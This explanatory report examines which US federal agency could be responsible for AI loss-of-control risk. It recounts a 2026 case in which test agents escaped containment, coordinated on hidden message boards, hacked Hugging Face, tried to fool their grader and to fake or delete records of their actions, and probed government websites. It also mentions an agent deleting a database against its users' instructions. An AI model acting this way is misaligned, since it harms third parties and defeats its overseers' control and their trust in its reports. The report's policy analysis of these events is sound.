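# Federal responsibility for AI misalignment and loss-of-control risk in the United States

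## What is loss-of-control risk, and what makes an agency responsible?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now sell and use AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks, such as writing and running software, with little human supervision. Agents sometimes do things that neither their developers nor their users wanted. In 2026, OpenAI's models hacked outside computer systems, part of a run of failures that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the most alarming yet. Researchers worry about a worse case, in which people lose control of an AI system and cannot regain it. Many U.S. federal bodies are involved with AI, but Congress has made none of them responsible for that danger. Whether it should, and which agency it should pick, depends on what the danger is and what a federal agency can lawfully do.

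### Misalignment, loss of control and self-replication

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without any obvious mistake, because developers train a model rather than write its behavior line by line. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, describes two ways it happens. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. Second, a model may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

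Most misalignment is a nuisance, but loss of control is much rarer and worse. It occurs when one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues argue that it requires capability, propensity and opportunity. Capability means that the system can hide what it is doing, carry out long plans and resist attempts to shut it down. Propensity means that it tends to use those abilities against people's wishes, either because it is misaligned or because somebody told it to. Opportunity depends on the people who deploy the system, who decide what it can access, what it has permission to do and how important the systems it interacts with are. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing may be able to set up new machines for itself, while a customer-service chatbot has no such opportunity.

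These conditions matter for government because an agency would have to look for each in a different place. By testing a finished model, officials can learn a fair amount about its capability. They learn less about its propensity, since models now regularly recognize when they are in a test. About opportunity they learn almost nothing, because that depends on the permissions a company's own engineers grant. (People could also lose control slowly, by handing more and more decisions to AI systems that never resist anyone. Bengio and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, and the proposals for a responsible agency mostly concern the active kind.)

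Self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself or its weights to computers its developer does not control, is one of the capabilities that could turn a lapse into a loss of control. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, but a working copy needs more than these. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on testing for such risks, defines self-replication as a system copying its weights, application code and software environment without human supervision. Self-replication is not yet loss of control if the developer can find and delete every copy.

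In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of the process. By May, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had shown a model copying itself from machine to machine across several countries, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave the model easy targets and told it to do this, so the result is evidence of what a model can do but not of whether it would do so without being told. Even so, the result makes much of the February judgment out of date.

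### How bad does it have to be?

A law about loss of control needs a threshold, and researchers do not agree on one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, tried to bring order to this in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and judged only 12 concrete enough to put a price on. They then ranked the 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From this they drew three degrees:

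- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction.

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues got this figure by adjusting a $1 billion threshold for inflation. The Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set that threshold in a 2011 assessment as the point where a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event.

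The scale is useful, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show an event that is high on one and low on the other. This weakness would affect how an agency handles a case that regulators would probably meet early, in which a model has copied itself to servers nobody can find but has so far done no damage. Judged by cost, this case is a Deviation, even though its persistence makes it far more serious. The 12 scenarios also don't help much with small events, since the least expensive one costs about $30 billion.

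Lawmakers have written or proposed definitions that differ just as widely. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that this arguably covers past incidents, such as one in which a coding agent wiped a company's database after its users had told it to change nothing. That case would not count under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because the users were clearly still in charge afterwards. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a still broader definition in a 2025 bill, which would include a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

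An agency using the senators' broad definition would probably have incidents to examine every week, while one using the narrow definition might have none until it was too late to do much about them. The government could reasonably use both, with the broad definition setting what an agency must monitor and the narrow one setting when it can use emergency powers.

### Why misuse is a different problem

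Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into a bank or designing a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues separate this malicious use from malfunctions, which include loss of control. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) also propose different work for the two risks. Against biological misuse, they recommend filtering training data and screening orders for synthetic DNA, while for loss of control they recommend tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. They describe AI behavior that undermines human control as already "a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

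Misuse has a human culprit, so a company can screen its users, and the government can investigate and prosecute anyone who gets through. Neither step helps when a loss of control starts on the developer's own computers, with an AI agent doing a task that an employee properly gave it.

Federal AI work has mostly addressed misuse, and the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is a fair example. According to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, Trump told agencies to strengthen cyber defenses and design a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) to engage with the government before release. He also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

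Some of this would help against a runaway agent too. A well-defended network resists an intruder whether or not a human sent it, and a test of hacking skill measures an ability that an escaping agent would need. The two problems also overlap, since a person could release a self-replicating agent on purpose, and the defenders might not be able to tell whether the release was deliberate. Work on misuse tends to leave out propensity, meaning what a system does when nobody has asked it to do harm.

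### How a federal agency gets its power

No federal agency has general authority to protect the public from every threat. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that agencies "are creatures of statute" and have only the authority Congress has given them. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) applies this principle to every reorganization of federal duties. The act of Congress that creates an agency, or gives it a mission and powers, is its authorizing statute.

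Courts have made reluctant agencies do what Congress ordered by statute. In 1973, for example, a federal court stopped the Nixon administration from dismantling the Office of Economic Opportunity, whose grant programs Congress had ordered to continue until 1975. The president has much more room to decide whether an agency acts if the statute only permits it to.

An agency also needs money, and it may spend only what Congress appropriates. If Congress funds one body for a job, the executive branch generally cannot transfer the funds to another body to do it. This constraint is severe for AI. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, note that many agencies are chronically short of funds and that technology companies outbid them for the experts they need.

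Even with a mandate and a budget, an agency can act on private companies only through powers that Congress has delegated. These can include rulemaking, investigation and enforcement. To make a rule, an agency usually publishes a proposal, invites public comments, answers them and issues a final rule that has the force of law. Investigation may include subpoenas and audits, and enforcement works through fines, settlements and lawsuits. Not every agency has these powers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the government's AI testing center, CAISI, writes standards that companies follow voluntarily. Sharma and Rozenshtein call such standards "soft" law.

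A president can move faster than Congress by issuing an executive order, but he cannot create new powers with it. As Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains, an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on authority that Congress has delegated to him, and a later president can generally revoke it. He can set priorities and tell agencies how to use the powers they already have. He cannot take a duty that Congress gave to a bureau in one Cabinet department and assign it to another department, according to the Justice Department's own legal office. (If Congress gave the power to the president himself, he may delegate it to an officer of his choice.)

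On September 29, 2026, for example, President Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. He could do this alone because the order concerned the government's own language. He asked Congress to write the term into law so that it would last.

On the same day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and therefore weaker still. Basu describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", which fairly describes its limits, because a company would not break any law merely by breaking the pact. Such agreements are attractive because they can be made quickly, and companies may accept terms that no agency could currently demand.

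### Five tests of responsibility

An agency can do valuable work on AI without being responsible for loss of control. Five tests separate the two.

1. A legal duty to watch the risk. Congress has ordered the agency, in words a court could enforce, to keep track of AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Permission to study AI is not enough, since a new director can drop an optional task.

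2. A right to see inside developers. The agency can demand records and access to models, including models in internal deployment, which a company uses on its own premises before or without public release. Without investigative powers, as Sharma and Rozenshtein point out, the government has to rely on outside sources such as whistleblowers, who may lose their careers for speaking. Access that a company grants as a favor does not pass, because the company can withdraw it when the findings become awkward.

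3. Power to order a stop. The agency can require a developer to halt a training run, take a model offline or hold back a release, and can go to court if the developer refuses.

4. A role in emergencies. Officials know in advance what the agency does, and who is in command, once a system is already loose. An order to the developer may not be enough by then. Air and colleagues observe that nobody can contain a self-spreading agent at a single point, because people have to disable every copy.

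5. Accountability to Congress. Some identifiable official has to answer for the agency's failures. Garvey and Sheffner (2021), in *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies*, list the tools that carry legal consequences, among them committee subpoenas, Senate consent to appointments, and impeachment. A House resolution of inquiry, by contrast, binds nobody.

These five tests are demanding. A duty to monitor the risk costs little, but the power to halt a training run could cost a company a great deal if officials used it wrongly. Experts disagree sharply about how likely severe loss of control is, and someone who thinks it very unlikely could consistently support the duty to monitor and oppose the power to halt training. Congress could also divide the five among several agencies, although someone would then have to make sure that no gaps were left between them.

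### A scenario

Suppose an AI company is testing a new agent on its own computers, months before any release. An employee gives the agent a routine task. While doing it, the agent uses a company account to rent servers from a provider in another country, copies its weights and software there, and starts the copy running. No person intended this, no criminal was involved, and the company has sold nothing to anyone. Engineers find the rental charge two days later and do not know whether the copy has made others. The agent was misaligned and it replicated itself. Whether this is also a loss of control depends on whether the company and the owners of the servers can find and shut down every copy, and nobody knows that yet on the day the engineers find the charge.

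## Who acted when OpenAI's agents broke out in 2026?

Something close to this scenario happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's list of key events does not include any copying of model weights, so the agents probably did not self-replicate. But nobody had told them to attack anyone, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice.

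### From the first signs to the break-in

The behavior was months old by then. The first entry in the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 is for April 20, when an agent wrote a stray file to an internal service that agents used for installing software. On May 8, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required files it could not open. The agent tried to break through to the internet and failed. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the note and added their own, using the service as a message board. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks or to have the agents talk to each other.

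By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and around then an internal team saw the message board and the forbidden access. On June 26, agents in a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. On-call staff traced it to the test, saw that agents were passing messages, and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The agents continued until the service crashed on July 4. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaws the company had found, and restarted the tests on July 7, while the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know what the message board meant.

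A day later, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face using flaws in the company's systems and login credentials that people had accidentally published. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator control of one cluster of machines and downloaded four private collections of source code.

OpenAI at first said that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. Three outside researchers whom the company let investigate reached a somewhat different view in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve and were looking for a way to fool the program that graded them. These agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that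 program worked.

### Two companies find the same intruder

Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its monitoring software flagged the intrusion, and its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" but could not name the model, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like hacking, so the staff ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines instead.

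OpenAI did not know the source either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 19 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network, where agents were again taking over systems, and staff began stopping the tests that day. On July 20 the two companies compared stolen credentials and found they matched. The alarm that led OpenAI to its agents was therefore about a break-in on its own network, and it came six days after the Hugging Face break-in had ended.

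On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced the breakout and said that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it corrected this, saying that the second model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. A law that applied only to public releases would therefore not have covered the model that did most of the damage.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on July 25. On July 29 it shut down another version from the same family, which it had overlooked.

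### Counting the agents

Published figures for the size of the attack differ widely, mostly because they count different things. OpenAI used two models and ran each as many separate agents at once. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* describes two agents, which is the number of models. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 that used the message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

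The 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The other commonly cited figure, roughly 17,600, is the number of actions Hugging Face recovered from its records for July 9 to July 13. Most of those actions failed, as the security company Recorded Future notes in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

### What the federal government did

Hugging Face had already called the FBI when OpenAI got in touch, according to a Reuters account in Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened a formal investigation. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but declined to specify them. Calling law enforcement was reasonable because, from the outside, the breach looked like a criminal using an AI tool. But the companies worked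 out for themselves where the agents came from.

Two other federal bodies had obvious reasons to take part. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, helps defend the country's networks, and CAISI tests frontier models. OpenAI mentions neither in its account of its initial response. It credits Hugging Face, the maker of the compromised software, the security company CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research, the two research groups whose staff carried out the independent review. The only government body OpenAI mentions in its July announcement is the UK's AI Security Institute, whose test results it cites. CISA or CAISI may have helped out of public view.

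Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, was briefed on the incident, and a White House official said he was monitoring the situation. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) mentions no order to OpenAI or any agency. The voluntary Accord followed about two months later.

Members of Congress were more active. By July 23, two days after the disclosure, House members had proposed two bills. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. The other would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by firms accredited by the Commerce Department. Senator Mark Warner, who had already proposed that the National Security Agency test such models before release, said the incident showed why that testing was needed. Congress had passed none of these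 proposals by early December.

Lawmakers also sent OpenAI written requests, and the company could choose how much to answer. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published a letter from the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, asking OpenAI for a briefing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did brief lawmakers. Representative Greg Casar sent questions on August 10 and wrote again after the technical report, complaining that OpenAI still had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, or addressed reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. In September, Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list, by September 24, of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment.

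By early December 2026, no federal agency had publicly announced a fine, lawsuit or other sanction against OpenAI over the breach. GSA, which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, announced a 27-month agreement to supply them with ChatGPT at half price from October 1. GSA isn't responsible for punishing companies, so the agreement is weak evidence that the government was indifferent to the breach, but it does show that the breach did little to disturb ordinary business.

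State officials used stronger tools. On August 4 a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and faulted it for failing to confirm that its testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings, gives their number as 15. On August 24 Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena, which OpenAI could not simply decline to answer the way it could a letter from a member of Congress.

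### Government websites and the Medicare portal

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that a different swarm of agents from the one that targeted Hugging Face had taken over a German wiki as a message board earlier in the year, and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Anthropic and Meta had also reported similar escapes by late August.

OpenAI's agents had already visited federal systems by August, when security specialists expected those systems to be breached next. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* quoted one executive who put the odds of a comparable federal incident at "seven out of 10". Others pointed to the government's aging networks and reliance on contractors.

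On September 25, the day after Senator Blumenthal's deadline, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several U.S. government websites. It is unclear whether his letter prompted the disclosure. The agents had taken public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC credentials, seen nonpublic SEC data or changed anything there (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, 2026). More seriously, the agents tried to hack the Education Department's website (DiMolfetta, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, 2026). All of this happened during testing (Moon, *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, 2026).

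The Census Bureau and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department, so the agents had visited the department that tests models like the ones they ran on. The public learned of this from OpenAI. Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) quotes Altman on an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents had used the internet in training and testing.

Australia fared worse than Hugging Face, which heard from OpenAI within a day or so of OpenAI's own discovery. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not find out until September, about three months after the breach, the publication Information Age reported in November 2026. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A government that relies on a developer's review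 to learn of such breaches will not hear about one until the review reaches it.

### A failure of alignment or of security?

OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, and the independent review gives that view considerable support. Wijk and colleagues, who used AI agents to help review about 1,300 very long transcripts, found agents that recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others researched how to fake or delete records of their actions because they wrongly believed the grader would check those records. About 7% of the transcripts contained faking, all of it small in scale.

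OpenAI's training may have encouraged some of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools did not work, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. In a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the independent investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

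Recorded Future's analysts see the breakout as a failure of governance. They argue that the agents used techniques human hackers have used for years, though their speed and ability to chain the steps together without help were new. The analysts accept that OpenAI may have needed to remove safeguards to measure what the models could do, but say it should then have tightened its other controls, with stricter isolation, live monitoring and automatic shutdown. They also insist that an agent's choices do not relieve the organization that deployed it of responsibility. Several practitioners, including one who said that "an agent's just a fast hacker at the end of the day", expressed similar views to Nextgov/FCW.

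The missed alarms are the best evidence for this side. Casar lists May 26, June 27 and July 5 as dates when OpenAI had a warning and let its evaluations continue. That is slightly harsh about July 5, when OpenAI took the compromised service offline, but the tests were running again two days later. An ordinary rule to stop a test after a serious alarm until somebody understands the alarm would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. The company says staff will get an alert within 30 minutes and work will pause automatically if they do not resolve the problem.

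In one experiment, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions. This suggests that the public version was much safer than the test version. However, every frontier model is tested before release, and even a rare tendency matters when a company launches tens of thousands of agents at once.

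Treating the breakout as a security failure seems to explain better how the agents got out, while treating it as an alignment failure explains better why they tried. If the problem were only security, Congress could write containment rules and assign them to an existing cybersecurity agency, which would be an inexpensive improvement. But that agency would have no reason to examine training, where OpenAI had rewarded some of the behavior that later caused the trouble. Existing cyber law would help less than better security practice, because computer-crime law mostly depends on what a person intended, and no person intended the breakout.

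### How the federal response scores

The known harm was modest. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently related to the tests. The incident looks like a Deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale, well short of bounded loss of control. Federal officials may therefore have been right to leave the cleanup to the companies. The five tests concern whether officials could have done anything else.

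No agency had a legal duty to watch for AI agents breaking out. Kratsios followed events by choice, and because nobody in government was counting such incidents, Senator Blumenthal had to ask OpenAI for a count.

OpenAI voluntarily gave private researchers access. Wijk and colleagues worked at its offices for six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, excluded the earlier training incidents and could remove nonpublic information from what they published. The researchers also say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers in, a concern that a federal inspector with a right of entry would not have. They say this worry affected some judgment calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

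OpenAI alone decided when to stop the test. The government has some power over AI companies. In June, Recorded Future notes, the Commerce Department temporarily used export controls to limit foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, and they may not let an official halt a test on a company's own computers. A stop order would have done the most good on June 27, when the staff on call let the run continue, but no official is known to have been aware of the run then.

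The government deserves partial credit for the emergency response, because Hugging Face knew to call the FBI. There is no public sign that any official then took command or activated a federal response plan. This was also an easy case, because OpenAI owned the machines its models ran on and wanted to shut them down. Even so, it did not find the last one until July 29.

Members of Congress questioned Altman because they had no official to question. They could not fairly blame any agency head for missing the alarms of May and June, since no agency had a duty to know about them.

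## Why do existing US laws fit autonomous AI badly?

Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in 2023 that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues quote her with approval in *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. She was right, because a company that uses an AI system to cheat its customers has still cheated them.

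Congress usually wrote regulatory statutes for situations that involve a person who acts with some state of mind, a product sold or used for a known purpose, a harm that has happened or can be estimated, and a place where the conduct occurs. When an AI agent acting on its own escapes from a developer's test, any of these may be missing.

### A person who intends something

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, dates from 1984. One of its central offenses applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and obtains information from it. Nearly every computer on the internet counts as protected.

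The Ninth Circuit was the first appeals court to apply those words to an AI agent, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Amazon wanted to block a browser assistant that the startup Perplexity had built to shop for its users. The assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and received directions back, but only the user's browser contacted Amazon. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, a term that includes companies. They held that the assistant was a tool and that the user was probably the one who had accessed Amazon, so they lifted an injunction against Perplexity.

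The Hugging Face breach had no such user. One could argue that a tool always belongs to somebody, and that OpenAI, which ran the agents for its own purposes, was the "whoever". The judges left room for this argument by declining to decide what would happen if a developer itself gained entry through its control of an agent. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the ruling by the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists agents that contact other systems directly among the open questions. But OpenAI's access would still have to be intentional. A company's criminal intent depends on the intent of specific employees, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, and no employee is known to have wanted the break-in.

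Prosecutors also have an offense that covers reckless conduct. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (*AI Gone Rogue*, 2026) argue that a company might commit it by running a model that is good at hacking with its safeguards off and some connection to outside systems. They cite a 1991 decision upholding the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university and military computers without further direction from him.

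Both points help prosecutors less than they seem to. The statute covers reckless damage, but only when the access that led to it was intentional, and Morris released his program on purpose. The theory also fits some escapes much better than others. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards for the test. Anthropic's models got into three organizations' systems during its own tests, which the company blamed on a configuration mistake that had left the tests connected to the internet. The CFAA does not punish a company for carelessly letting software loose.

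The law firm Mishcon de Reya, discussing British computer-crime law in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, raises the question of a new offense of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. Such an offense would fit an escape far better than anything now in the CFAA, although it would still operate only after the fact.

### A product with a purpose

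Most federal safety regulators supervise a particular kind of product. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, regulates medical devices. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device includes a machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease. The agency can therefore regulate software that a company sells for reading X-rays.

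A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and the same model may read X-rays and write tax software. A research prototype is even harder to classify. The one involved in the Hugging Face breach had no customers, label or sector, so a regulator whose authority depends on a product's intended use would have had no basis for regulating it.

### A harm that somebody can estimate

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) points out that the word "likely" lets the FTC sue before anyone is hurt.

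The FTC's authority works well for leaked passwords, because companies have leaked many and the agency can show what usually follows. To stop a test of an AI agent, however, the FTC would have to persuade a judge that the test was likely to injure consumers and that the injury outweighed the value of what the company would learn. Experts disagree so much about the probability of severe loss of control that either side could find a credible expert to support almost any estimate.

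The CFAA has a smaller version of the same problem. A victim who sues under the provision at issue in the Amazon case must show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face could probably meet that threshold with its cleanup costs, but no one could yet sue under the provision over a hidden copy that has done no damage.

### A place where it happens

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 gives the president wide powers over foreign transactions once he declares an emergency, but the threat must have "its source in whole or substantial part outside the United States". Export controls also depend on location or nationality, because they apply when someone sends a controlled item abroad or gives a foreign national access to it.

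An AI agent can move between domestic and foreign jurisdictions in minutes. While it runs in a Virginia data center, it is a domestic matter. If it copies itself to a server in another country, it becomes partly a foreign one, and the copy may then rent machines back in the United States. Each border crossing changes the applicable law, and often the responsible department, even though the danger hardly changes.

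### The escaped copy under six laws

The table shows what officials could do under each of six bodies of law in the earlier scenario, where an agent rents servers abroad and starts a copy of itself there.

| Law | What it could reach | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Computer crime (CFAA) | A later break-in by the copy, if prosecutors can tie it to a person's intent | The provider rented out the servers willingly, so the copying may not be unauthorized access |
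| Consumer protection (FTC Act) | False public promises about containment; a compulsory industry study | No consumer has bought or lost anything |
| Product safety (Consumer Product Safety Act) | A household product that runs the model | The agent is not an article for consumers |
| Export controls | The transfer of the weights, if they needed a license | A license rule cannot bring the copy back |
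| Defense Production Act | The developer's records, by subpoena | No clear power to halt a test |
| Emergency economic powers (IEEPA) | Payments to the foreign provider | The threat began at an American company |

The scenario is awkward for prosecutors because the agent rents its servers. The attack on Hugging Face would be plain hacking if a person had carried it out. But an agent that pays for servers with an account it was already using may have exceeded its instructions without hacking anybody. The company could sue or dismiss an employee who did this, but not an agent.

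### Powers meant for war and sanctions

The last three laws in the table give the government its strongest powers over AI companies, and Congress wrote all three for other purposes.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could steer industry toward military needs. The original law let the president requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let that power expire in 1953. The president therefore cannot use the Act to seize a developer's servers, but can still use it to subsidize production, require companies to prioritize certain contracts, allocate scarce materials and collect information.

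The most useful power here is in section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden relied on the Act in an October 2023 executive order requiring developers of powerful models to report on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. Critics objected that the Act concerns production, not restrictions on it. Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing because safety testing is part of how a company makes a sophisticated product. They conceded that the order was unusual, because the government had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, while Biden wanted ongoing reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

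Stopping a developer would require a much more creative use of existing law. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the Commerce Department could allocate AI chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. They call this "unprecedentedly aggressive", and the government has not used the allocation power since the Cold War ended.

Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. A later defense bill moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). On October 8, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) still announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under the Act, which suggests that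 at least the funding power survived the deadline. Even so, it would be unwise to base permanent monitoring of AI developers on a law that Congress sometimes lets lapse.

Export controls are quicker to use, because the Commerce Department can write directly to a company and impose a license requirement at once, as it did in August 2022 with the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to China and Russia. The department also keeps a list of items, which can include software and data, that companies need a license to export. However, a company that runs a model on its own machines with only American staff exports nothing, no matter how dangerous the model is. Some of the rules depend on what the exporter knows or has reason to suspect about how the buyer will use the item. If a model escapes, there is no buyer, and the developer may not know that an export has taken place.

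Under IEEPA, the president could forbid American companies to pay or serve the foreign provider hosting the copy, which might persuade the provider to cooperate. The order would have to be based on a declared national emergency. An existing one, declared in 2015, concerns malicious cyber activity by people located abroad, and in the scenario there are no such people. Government lawyers could reasonably argue that a copy running on foreign servers is a foreign threat in "substantial part", but only once the copy has left the United States. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether these include model weights.

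The closest thing to a federal power to shut down AI is Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934. In a national emergency, it lets the president close or take over any device that emits radio waves in a certain frequency range and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Many computers technically qualify, but servers connected by optical fiber may not, which would seriously limit the law's use in data centers. Bullock and colleagues report that no president has ever used the section, and they doubt that one would use it to regulate AI.

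### Why courts may refuse to stretch old words

Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law as long as it was reasonable, which gave some help to agencies that read old statutes broadly. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The case concerned a federal law that let the government put observers on fishing boats. An agency had required herring boats to pay for the observers, though Congress had not clearly said they should. The Court held that judges must decide the best reading of a statute themselves.

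The parallel with AI is fairly close, because an agency that wanted to place inspectors inside AI companies at the companies' expense would need a statute that provides for inspectors. But *Loper Bright* leaves agencies the discretion that Congress has plainly given them. Section 705 lets the president collect whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", so a reporting rule under it has a decent chance in court, while a claim that a data center is a navigational aid has no similar grant of discretion to support it.

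Agencies that claim large powers face a second obstacle, the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Supreme Court held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for a step of such economic and political importance. It was especially wary of an agency that discovers "in a long-extant statute an unheralded power". A licensing system for frontier AI based on a 1934 radio law or a 1950 mobilization law would closely fit that description.

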